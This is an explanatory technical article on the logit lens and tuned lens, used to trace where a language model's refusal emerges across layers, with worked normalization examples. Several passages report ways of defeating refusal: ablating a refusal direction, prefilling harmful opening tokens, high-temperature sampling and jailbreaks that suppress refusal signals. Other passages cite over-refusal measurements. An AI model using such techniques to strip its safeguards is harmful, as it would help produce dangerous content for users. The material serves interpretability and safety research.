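# Logit lens and tuned lens: tracing refusal and compliance across a language model's layers

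## What the model computes before it refuses

The logit lens and the tuned lens are two methods for reading a language model's internal state partway through its calculation. A language model is a neural network that receives a text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. It processes the text in a series of steps called layers, and a lens turns the state after any one layer into next-word scores. Researchers use both lenses to study refusal. For example, a chat model usually declines a request for help with a burglary, and researchers can use a lens to estimate the layer at which the words of a refusal start to outscore the words of a helpful answer.

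### From the request to the first word

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early open-weight chat model from Meta, for "detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house". Its reply began "I cannot fulfill your request". The model goes through several steps before it produces the word "I".

Software first places the request in a chat template, which adds markers for the start of the user's turn, its end, and the start of the assistant's turn. The text then ends where the answer should begin. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a starting vector for each token. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers.

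From here on, each token position keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, while a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the two additions at layer $\ell$ as

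$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters the layer and $h_\ell$ the one that leaves it. (For simplicity the equations omit the normalization inside each layer.) After all $L$ layers, the final vector $h_L$ is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts wrote along the way. The course notes in Northeastern University's *Week 1* lay the vectors out as a grid, with a column for each token and a step up the column for each layer. Every cell of the grid holds a vector with the same number of coordinates. That makes it possible to take a vector from the middle of a column and feed it to the parts of the model that normally receive only the top one, though nothing guarantees that the coordinates mean the same thing halfway up.

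Two steps turn the top vector into word scores. The final normalization rescales it. In most current models this is root mean square normalization, or RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, defined as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of coordinates and $g_i$ is the gain, a multiplier for coordinate $i$ that the model learned in training. For example, the vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, so with both gains at 1 the output is (0.2, 1.4). The vector (10, 70) gives the same output, because multiplying the input by any positive constant leaves the output unchanged. Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm as a replacement for LayerNorm that needs less computation. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. The original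 transformer used LayerNorm; Llama is among the later models that use RMSNorm, according to *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025).

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the normalized vector gives that token's score, its logit $z_y$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

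$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_L), \qquad p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. In the burglary example, the chosen token was "I". The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again to score candidates for the next one.

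### The last prompt position

The model uses the final vector at each position to score possible next tokens, so the first token of the reply depends on the vector at the last token of the prompt. That token is normally the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Attention in these models only reaches backward, so this is the only prompt position that can draw on the complete request and the template around it. Requests are also easier to compare at this position because, with a fixed template, the last token is always the same, and any difference between two requests' vectors there must come from the earlier text.

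In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) trace refusals with a tuned lens, by default at the last prompt position. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives some independent support for looking at template tokens. When the researchers inserted the tokens that open an assistant's turn into a response already under way, the states at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than the state at the last generated word did. The last position is still a convention, and Epifantsev and colleagues used the fifth token from the end for one measurement on Llama-3.1-8B.

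A reading at this position covers only one token of the reply, but it can help identify refusals because they tend to be recognizable from their first words. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and that a Gemma model from Google opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. They also compared safety-trained models with their base versions, which lacked that training, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, a measure of how far distribution $q$ is from distribution $p$ that equals zero when the two agree. Along the text of a harmful answer, the divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later, which indicates that safety training had mostly changed how a reply starts.

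The first words of a response in turn strongly influence the rest. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no refusal training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are less uniform. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the wording of the refusals. The refusals were explicit overall, but the classification also has a category for implicit ones, which leave the reader to infer the refusal or express reluctance without negating the requested act. Even an explicit refusal can take more than one token to recognize. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that a few tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing, but a first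 "I" alone does not confirm it.

How reliably a reply's opening shows whether the model refused depends on the model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran 7,664 prompts from public test suites through six commercial models and counted refusals in two ways, by matching stock opening phrases and by having two other models judge the whole reply. Jordan's instructions to the judges count it as a refusal when a user asks for a fake review and the model offers marketing tips instead, which it can do without a stock opening phrase. Phrase matching put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Anthropic's Opus 5, phrase matching gave a lower rate than the judges, 7.0% against 11.5%, because Opus 5 opens its refusals conversationally.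 A lens reading of the first response token is subject to both kinds of error.

When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, the last prompt position scores the first word of the reasoning, which may have nothing to do with refusing. In an example from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 concluded in its reasoning that it must refuse, and only then replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The same researchers trained GPT-5 to give whatever part of an answer is safe and to redirect the user, so many of its replies fall between refusal and compliance, and no single opening word identifies them.

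### What "the model decided" can mean

A statement such as "the model decided to refuse by layer 15" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the coming refusal can already be decoded from the state at layer 15, that refusal words are already favoured there, or that the outcome would by then be hard to change.

Evidence for decodability usually comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "refused" or "answered", from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. Howard and colleagues trained one on the residual stream at the last prompt position, before the model has produced any output. It estimates the probability of a refusal as $\sigma(w^\top h_\ell + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not whether later layers use it.

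A model can also represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. *Minionese* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a signal for the harmfulness of a request at the instruction and a separate signal for refusal at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, suppressed the refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place, so a probe for harm would still have flagged those prompts.

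A lens ranks possible next tokens using the model's state at an intermediate layer. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix to that state, and the tuned lens does the same after a trained correction. Refusal words such as "I" or "Sorry" may rank above or below "Sure" or "Here". This requires no prompts labelled as refused or answered. But the ranking covers only the next token, and at a middle layer it describes what the model would write if the remaining layers added nothing, although those layers can reverse the order.

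Even a clear lead at the last layer does not guarantee the outcome. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven open-weight models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new replies at a temperature of 2.0. Temperature divides all logits before the softmax, so at 2.0 a lead of 2 logits shrinks to 1, and the favoured token goes from 7.4 times as probable as its rival to 2.7 times. On average, 91.9% of the refusals persisted. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts.

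Refusals can also vary under ordinary settings. Jordan took benign prompts that a model had refused and gave each one to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of these prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. Jordan treats these percentages as order-of-magnitude estimates because they depend heavily on how borderline replies are handled. When Qi and colleagues started the reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models that had almost never complied did so in more than half of cases. In all these experiments, refusal was the more likely outcome, but a modest intervention was enough to change it.

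To find out what causes a model to refuse, researchers have to intervene inside it, and they most often do so using the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed this direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing the direction from the residual stream largely stopped 13 open-weight chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Many later studies, including one by Epifantsev and colleagues, instead take the difference between activations on prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, which comes closer to capturing refusal itself.

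Later work casts doubt on Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction mediates refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals for lack of capability, and reports a geometrically distinct direction for each. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that a model may represent refusal in other ways besides a direction that steers it. The original experiments are still good evidence that the direction has a causal effect, but a model may represent refusal even at a layer where that direction is absent.

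### Refusals that come from outside the model

Some refusals never pass through the chat model's residual stream, because companies that sell access to a model often run separate classifiers beside it. Jordan distinguishes three places where a request can fail: a classifier that stops it before or during generation, the model's own written reply, and a filter on the finished output. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a request that a classifier stops before any output returns the stop reason "refusal", empty content, and an output token count of zero.

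These blocks can make up most of a published refusal rate. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, which testers use to measure over-refusal. In Jordan's August 2026 run, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the set's 1,319 prompts to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2% in writing, so the classifier accounted for 73.7% of the combined refusal rate. Over all 7,664 prompts, there were 794 blocks and 790 written refusals. Other models in the same test had few or no input blocks, and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none. Li and colleagues tested a different set of models and attributed 2% of their results to a safety filter.

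A lens on the chat model cannot show such a decision, because another system made it. This is a minor problem for lens studies, which need access to a model's activations. Outside researchers therefore run them on open-weight models on their own machines, where there is no provider's filter unless they install one. The problem is more serious when someone compares a lens trace with refusal rates from a commercial service. Jordan used the stop reasons and error codes that the providers return to separate the filter's refusals from the model's. A refusal rate calculated without this step may mostly reflect the filter.

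## Reading an intermediate layer with the logit lens

In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. At the time, most researchers studying the internals of transformers focused on attention. To see what a model would predict after each layer, nostalgebraist took the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into word scores and applied it to the vectors from intermediate layers. The model was OpenAI's GPT-2, mainly its largest version, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

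### What the lens showed on GPT-2

The main test text was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave words of the right grammatical type, and the layers after those gave better guesses, which the last layers refined. After "model with 175", for example, the top guess was "million" for a while but a comma by the end (the paper's next word is "billion"). By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually near the top of the list even where it was not yet first, so the post also plotted its rank among all tokens by score.

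The layer at which a word first ranked high depended heavily on the text. One passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", so the model only had to copy the second "plasma". It predicted the word correctly, but the word ranked low until the last few layers.

GPT-2 appears to retain more of the input word than the first logit lens plots suggested. In those plots, the readout after layer 1 already resembled the final output far more than the input, as if the model discarded the input word immediately. After publication, commenters pointed out that Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Reversing the order made the jump after the input much smaller. Input words also often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

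In May 2021 nostalgebraist released a notebook that extended the method. It covered models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including the GPT-Neo family, and treated attention and MLP parts separately. It also included a modified readout for models on which the original worked badly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain that the plain lens had failed on GPT-Neo, and that the modified version passes the intermediate state through the model's last layer before unembedding it. This helped only partly. In their example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The two versions produce different numbers, so anyone publishing a trace needs to state which one they used.

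### The formula and a worked example

For layer $\ell$, the logit lens gives token $y$ the probability

$$p_\ell(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_\ell)\big)_y .$$

This is the model's own output formula with $h_\ell$ in place of the final state $h_L$. It needs no training and has no settings to choose. (nostalgebraist's original plots left out the learned multipliers of the normalization. The current form includes them.)

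A model with two-number vectors, three layers and a three-token vocabulary is small enough to work through by hand. Its unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Sorry", (−1, 0) for "Sure" and (0, 1) for "The", and both gains are 1. At the last prompt position, the residual stream is (0.2, 2) after layer 1, (1, 1) after layer 2 and (3, 1) after layer 3.

To read layer 1, square the two coordinates, which gives 0.04 and 4. Their mean is 2.02, and the root of that is 1.42. Dividing the state by 1.42 gives (0.14, 1.41). Multiplying by the three rows gives logits of 0.14 for "Sorry", −0.14 for "Sure" and 1.41 for "The". The exponentials of these are 1.15, 0.87 and 4.08, which add up to 6.10, so the probability of "Sorry" is 1.15 / 6.10, or 0.19. The other layers work the same way:

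| After layer | State | Root mean square | Logits: Sorry, Sure, The | Probabilities: Sorry, Sure, The |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 2) | 1.42 | 0.14, −0.14, 1.41 | 0.19, 0.14, 0.67 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00, −1.00, 1.00 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 2.24 | 1.34, −1.34, 0.45 | 0.68, 0.05, 0.28 |

"Sorry" starts as the second most likely word, with a probability of 0.19. It is as likely as "The" after layer 2, at 0.47, and the most likely word after layer 3, at 0.68. The last row is the model's real output. "Sorry" is more likely than "Sure" from the start, so the layer at which refusal becomes most likely depends on which words it is compared with.

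### Why it can work, and what it assumes

The logit lens can work because all layers add to the same residual stream. If $F_k$ stands for what layer $k$ adds, the model's final logits are

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big).$$

Setting the whole sum to zero leaves the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues show.

This substitution distorts the reading if the later layers add a similar vector on every prompt. The model may have come to rely on that addition as a constant, and the lens removes it. Suppose that layer 3 in the example always adds (2, 0). Adding this to the layer 1 state produces (2.2, 2) and a probability of 0.49 for "Sorry", whereas the lens gives 0.19. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues call zero a "somewhat arbitrary" replacement value.

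The lens also relies on each coordinate meaning the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output. Suppose layer 1 stored its state with the coordinates swapped, as (2, 0.2), and layer 2 swapped them back. The model's output would stay the same, but the lens at layer 1 would put "Sorry" at 0.75. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why real models might keep one set of coordinates. Layers add to their input, so passing a vector on unchanged is easy to learn. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over one big one. These are reasons to expect rough agreement between layers, but the plain lens can still fail, as it did on GPT-Neo, even when a model's layers add to a shared vector.

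The equation above also requires a pre-norm model, which normalizes the input to each attention or MLP part but not the residual stream itself. Most current language models have this design. The original transformer and the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero instead normalize the stream after each addition. To read the Leela network, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set the later attention and MLP outputs to zero but kept the later normalizations. They found many chess puzzles for which a middle layer favoured the winning move and the final output did not.

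### The procedure step by step

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used the lens on a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to study why models use words they have been told to avoid. A refusal trace needs the same steps:

1. **Apply the exact chat template.** The text must end with the tokens that open the assistant's turn. When several prompts run together, software pads the shorter ones, so the code has to find the last real token of each.
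2. **Store the state after every layer.** The Transformers library from Hugging Face, which many researchers use to run open-weight models, can return these states as a list. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list holds the embedding output and then one state per layer. A 32-layer model thus gives 33 entries, and entry 15 belongs to the fifteenth layer. Rana counts from 0, which makes the same layer number 14.
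3. **Normalize once.** It is safest to call the model's own final normalization. Google's Gemma models, for instance, add 1 to the stored weights to get the gains, and a hand-written version can easily miss this.
4. **Unembed.** Multiply the normalized vector by the model's unembedding matrix, then apply the softmax over the whole vocabulary.
5. **Record the probability and rank of each chosen token.** The token for a word with a space before it usually differs from the token for the same word without one, so the record should give the exact tokens. (Which tokens should stand for refusal is a separate choice.)
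6. **Compare the last layer with the model's real output.** The logits from step 4 must equal the ones that the model itself produces for the same prompt.

A token can rank first and still have a low probability. Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) used *LensLapse*, a browser tool for logit-lens readings, to examine the small model Pythia-70M on the text "The capital of Japan is the city of". The top-ranked token was "business" after layer 3, "capital" after layer 4 and "Tokyo" after layers 5 and 6. The answer looks settled from rank alone, but the final probability of "Tokyo" was only 0.082.

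It also helps to confirm that the answer begins at the position being read. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied factual questions and found that some models without chat training often opened with a filler word, which pushed the answer to a later position. They added three worked examples to each prompt, then required the first token to belong to an accepted answer in more than 70% of fully correct replies. Their main models reached 96% or more.

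Rana applied the logit lens to prompts that called for a single word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana ran each prompt once unchanged and once with an instruction not to use that word. The layers are numbered 0 to 27, and the word's probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 in every condition, then rose steeply. For prompts where the word was highly likely without the instruction, the readings with the instruction differed by whether the model obeyed it. When the model used the forbidden word, the word's average probability kept rising, to 0.86 at the last layer. The probability peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 when the model avoided the word, so a trace that stopped at layer 25 would have missed most of the instruction's effect.

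### The last-layer check and the double-normalization bug

Okada and colleagues' software runs the comparison in step 6 and stops if a model fails it. In their PyTorch code, the lens output at the last layer exactly matched the model's own logits. Rana ran the check on every prompt.

The most common reason for failing it is that, for many models, the library in step 2 applies the final normalization to the last entry in the list of states but leaves the earlier entries raw. Code that treats every entry alike then normalizes the last one twice. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) confirms this for GPT-2. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, entry 12 of the list differs from the raw output of the twelfth layer. Hugging Face's documentation notes that some models normalize or otherwise process the last state before returning it, so each model has to be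 checked.

In the worked example above, a second normalization would change nothing, because the normalized vector already has a root mean square of 1 and the gains are all 1. Real models have unequal gains, and a second normalization applies them again. Suppose the gains were 1 and 2. Normalizing the last state (3, 1) once gives (1.34, 0.89), and "Sorry" is the top token with a probability of 0.59. Normalizing the result again gives (1.18, 1.57), which lowers "Sorry" to 0.39 and makes "The" the top token at 0.57.

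Ruscio and Thompson made this mistake in an earlier version of their paper and later measured the damage. On 50 questions per model, they counted how often the lens at the last layer had the same top token as the model itself:

| Model | Normalized once | Normalized twice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 96% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 64% |
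| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 98% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 16% |

The bug is hard to notice without the check. Even for Qwen2.5-3B, the doubly normalized logits correlated at 0.956 with the correct ones, so a plot of them could look reasonable. But the bug affected the paper's conclusions. The earlier version reported that strengthening the correct answer in the final state almost never changed Qwen2.5-3B's answer. In the corrected version, the same kind of edit made the correct answer's first token rank first in 90.7% of the model's failures. Ruscio and Thompson also changed their prompts and samples, so the bug may not explain the whole difference. The first version of Rana's paper had the same bug, and Rana reran all the experiments.

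In a refusal trace, the error would distort only the last point. It could look like a sudden reversal in the final layer, which a reader might mistake for a finding. The usual remedy is a hook, a small function that copies a vector while the model runs. Okada and colleagues copy each layer's raw output, and Ruscio and Thompson copy the vector that enters the final normalization. Skipping the normalization for the last entry also works if the model returns that entry already normalized.

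Small, harmless mismatches can remain because the arithmetic has limited precision. In additional tests on Qwen3 models, Ruscio and Thompson found that every remaining disagreement about the top token was an exact tie in the model's own logits. Coarser number formats cause more mismatches. When Okada and colleagues compressed Pythia-70M's weights to 8-bit integers, the top token at the last layer matched the full-precision model in only 52% or 71% of cases, depending on the compression method. Storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32 bits kept the agreement at 100%. Rana, who ran the main experiments in a 16-bit format, found that processing the same prompt in different batches changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003 and at most 0.18. Differences between layers or prompts that are smaller than this noise mean little.

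Passing the check shows that the code normalizes and unembeds correctly. It cannot detect a wrong chat template, because the lens and the model would both receive the same wrong text. Okada and colleagues note that intermediate predictions can be unreliable even when they are computed correctly, so passing the check doesn't make the earlier readings trustworthy.

### Reading one attention head or one MLP block

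The same projection can show which parts of the model push a word's score up or down. A layer's attention output is the sum of the outputs of its heads, parallel units that each gather information from other positions. The outputs of the heads and the MLP have the same length as the residual stream, so the unembedding matrix can turn any of them into word scores. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) describes a toolkit with hooks that capture the attention and MLP outputs for this purpose.

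A single component needs a different treatment in the normalization step. Researchers usually divide its output $u$ by the root mean square of the complete final state, not by its own:

$$c_u(y) = \frac{w_y \cdot (g \odot u)}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_L)},$$

where $w_y$ is the unembedding row for token $y$, $g$ is the vector of gains and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. This method is known as direct logit attribution. With the divisor fixed, the contributions of the embedding and all components add up to the token's final logit. In Rana's experiment, the MLP in the last layer contributed 12.4 logits to the forbidden word when the model used it and 9.7 when the model avoided it. Attention in that layer pushed against the word, by 0.8 and 1.2 logits respectively.

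These contributions are easy to mistake for the effect of removing a component. Removing one also changes the root mean square of the final state, and with it the score of every token. The worked example, again with both gains at 1, shows how large the gap can be. The final state (3, 1) is the sum of the state after layer 1 and the two later additions, and the final logit of "Sorry" is 1.34:

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "Sorry", divisor fixed | Drop in "Sorry" if removed |
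|---|---|---|---|
| State after layer 1 | (0.2, 2) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Added by layer 2 | (0.8, −1) | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Added by layer 3 | (2, 0) | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sum | (3, 1) | 1.34 | 0.65 |

Layer 3 seems to supply two thirds of the logit for "Sorry", but removing it would lower that logit by only a quarter. By this method, layer 3 also contributes nothing to "The", although it lowers that token's logit from 1 to 0.45 by making the final state larger. Normalizing each part by its own root mean square does not solve the problem, because the three scores for "Sorry" would then add up to 2.44 instead of its actual logit.

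In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the gap for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's fixed-divisor score for the correct next word with the change in that word's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and normalized again. On 1,000 text sequences, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without this kind of normalization, which confirms that the normalization causes it. Even the exact calculation covers only a head's direct effect on the output. A head can also change what later layers do, and researchers have to alter its output and run the rest of the model again to measure that.

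## Checking for normalization errors and unreliable early layers

A lens can reproduce the model's output exactly at the last layer and still give misleading results at earlier layers. During training, the final normalization and unembedding matrix receive only last-layer states. Intermediate states can differ from these in length, in the size of individual coordinates, and in what the coordinates represent. Simple measurements can detect most of the resulting errors.

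### What the division and the gain each do

Writing $r_\ell$ for $\mathrm{RMS}(h_\ell)$, the logit lens gives token $y$ the logit

$$z_{\ell,y} = \sum_i w_{y,i}\,g_i\,\frac{h_{\ell,i}}{r_\ell} = \frac{1}{r_\ell}\,(g \odot w_y)\cdot h_\ell ,$$

so the margin between two tokens $a$ and $b$ is

$$z_{\ell,a} - z_{\ell,b} = \frac{1}{r_\ell}\,\big(g \odot (w_a - w_b)\big)\cdot h_\ell .$$

The divisor $r_\ell$ is positive and the same for every token at a given layer and position, so it cannot change which token ranks higher or the sign of a margin. It does change the probabilities, because doubling $r_\ell$ halves every margin, just as doubling the temperature would. Since $r_\ell$ differs from layer to layer, a 2-logit margin at layer 10 and a 2-logit margin at layer 20 can come from very different margins before the division.

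The gain behaves differently because it has a separate value for each coordinate. In the formula, it can be applied to the unembedding row instead of the state, so the lens in effect scores token $y$ with the row $g \odot w_y$. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) uses the same step to trace word scores back through a model's layers. Changing the gains changes every token's row, which can change how the tokens rank. In the three-token example from the previous section, the state after layer 2 was (1, 1), and "Sorry" and "The" tied at a logit of 1. Gains of 1 and 2 would give "The" a logit of 2 and leave "Sorry" at 1, while gains of 2 and 1 would swap those logits.

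A large gain can be useful at the last layer if the coordinate is usually small there. If the same coordinate is large at a middle layer, the gain exaggerates it. A quick test is to compute the lens again with all gains set to 1. If refusal and compliance words swap ranks, the first ordering depended on gains that the model never learned for that layer.

Some descriptions of the lens omit the normalization. For example, the survey by Barez and colleagues gives the formula as $W_U h_\ell$. For the final state (3, 1) in the example, this formula gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.88, while the model's actual output is 0.68. If the normalization's gains are unequal, the formula could also produce a different top token from the model's.

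### A weak state looks like a strong one

RMSNorm removes differences in length between states, so (3, 1) and (0.03, 0.01) produce the same logits, and both give "Sorry" a probability of 0.68. Real implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.00001, a common value, the shorter state's logits are only 1% smaller.

Later layers would affect the two states very differently. Suppose the next layer adds (−0.1, 0.2) to each. The long state becomes (2.9, 1.2), and "Sorry" falls from 0.68 to 0.65. The short state becomes (−0.07, 0.21), and "Sorry" falls from 0.68 to 0.11. An early lead for refusal words can therefore come from a state that any later layer could easily overwrite, and the lens plot would not show this.

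In an ordinary model, though, the length of the last state doesn't measure confidence. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove that with a final normalization, the training loss has no gradient along the direction of the last state, so the model cannot improve its predictions just by making that vector longer. When they removed the final normalization without another control on length, the logits grew rapidly during training.

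Plotting $r_\ell$ next to the lens reading reveals the problem. Another option is to divide every layer's state by the last layer's root mean square, the divisor that direct logit attribution uses:

$$\tilde m_\ell = \frac{1}{r_L}\,\big(g \odot (w_a - w_b)\big)\cdot h_\ell .$$

If the final state is (3, 1), the short state (0.03, 0.01) has a margin of 0.03 for "Sorry" over "Sure" on this scale, compared with 2.68 in the ordinary lens. Because the divisor is fixed, the change in $\tilde m_\ell$ from one layer to the next is exactly what that layer added to the margin. The fixed divisor does not correct for changes in what the coordinates mean.

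### When one coordinate dwarfs the rest

The division can also make a clear preference almost disappear. For example, a model might have four coordinates and four tokens, with each token's logit equal to one normalized coordinate and all gains equal to 1. The state (1, −1, 0.5, 0) has a root mean square of 0.75. After division, the first two coordinates differ by 2.67, so the first token is 14 times as probable as the second. If the fourth coordinate is 50 instead of 0, the root mean square rises to 25.0 and the difference shrinks to 0.08. The first token is then only 1.08 times as probable as the second, although neither of their original coordinates has changed, and the fourth token becomes the most probable, with a logit of 2.00.

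In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found coordinates of this kind in many models. In Llama-2-7B, the largest had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median magnitude in the same layer was 0.2. One such value among 4,096 coordinates raises the root mean square to at least 41, so normalization shrinks a coordinate of median size to less than 0.005. The large values always occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533. They appeared abruptly at layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30 and faded in the last layers.

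How far the gain offsets such a value depends on which of its two effects is at issue:

- **The outlier's own push on the logits.** A small gain on that coordinate removes most of this. In the example, a gain of 0.01 on the fourth coordinate lowers the fourth token's logit from 2.00 to 0.02. The same gain works at every layer, provided that the outlier stays in one place.
- **The shrinking of everything else.** A small gain on the outlier does nothing about this, because the model computes the root mean square before it applies the gain. Gains of about 33 on the other three coordinates would restore the difference of 2.67. But at a layer without the outlier, the same gains would produce a difference of 89. One set of gains can only suit one outlier size, and training chooses it for the last layer.

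In Llama-2-7B the outliers are large in the middle and fade at the end, so the gains cannot be right for both.

Whether this affects a refusal trace depends on the position. Sun and colleagues found the large values at only a few tokens. In Llama-2-13B they occurred only at the first token of the text, and in Llama-2-7B and its chat version also at the first period or newline. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B they also occurred at other punctuation and at words such as "and" or "of", mostly early in long texts. The last prompt position often won't have these values, but it is worth checking because several chat templates, including Qwen's, end in a newline. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, a state with these values keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers and across different inputs. A lens at such a position would show almost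 the same words for every prompt.

Other outliers affect most positions. Sun and colleagues found 10 coordinates in Llama-2-7B that were moderately large at many tokens and layers, and these did not include the two massive ones. Belrose and colleagues describe a similar problem with a few very high-variance coordinates, spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia-12B, layer 4 introduced two that dominated the statistics of the states from that layer on.

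You can check for outliers by squaring the coordinates at the position of interest and computing what share of the total comes from the largest few. In the example with the value of 50, one coordinate accounts for 99.9%. If the share is high, you can replace those coordinates with their average last-layer values in a copy of the state and compute the lens again. Only the copy should be changed, because the model may depend on the original values. When Sun and colleagues set the massive values to zero in Llama-2-7B as it ran, its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual averages changed almost nothing, which suggests that they act as constants and carry little information about the prompt.

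Newer architectures may not get rid of massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel used only to produce the output. The models rebuilt the outlier inside that channel.

### LayerNorm and extra normalization steps

GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, applies the gain and then adds a learned offset $\beta$. The lens logit becomes

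$$z_{\ell,y} = \frac{(g \odot w_y)\cdot h_\ell - \mu_\ell\, s_y}{\sigma_\ell} + w_y \cdot \beta, \qquad s_y = \sum_i g_i\, w_{y,i}.$$

Subtracting the mean gives little protection against outliers. In the four-coordinate example, the difference between the first two coordinates after LayerNorm without an offset is 2.70 when the fourth coordinate is 0, but 0.09 when it is 50. The subtraction can also change token ranks, because an outlier raises $\mu_\ell$, which lowers the scores of tokens with a large $s_y$ more than those of other tokens.

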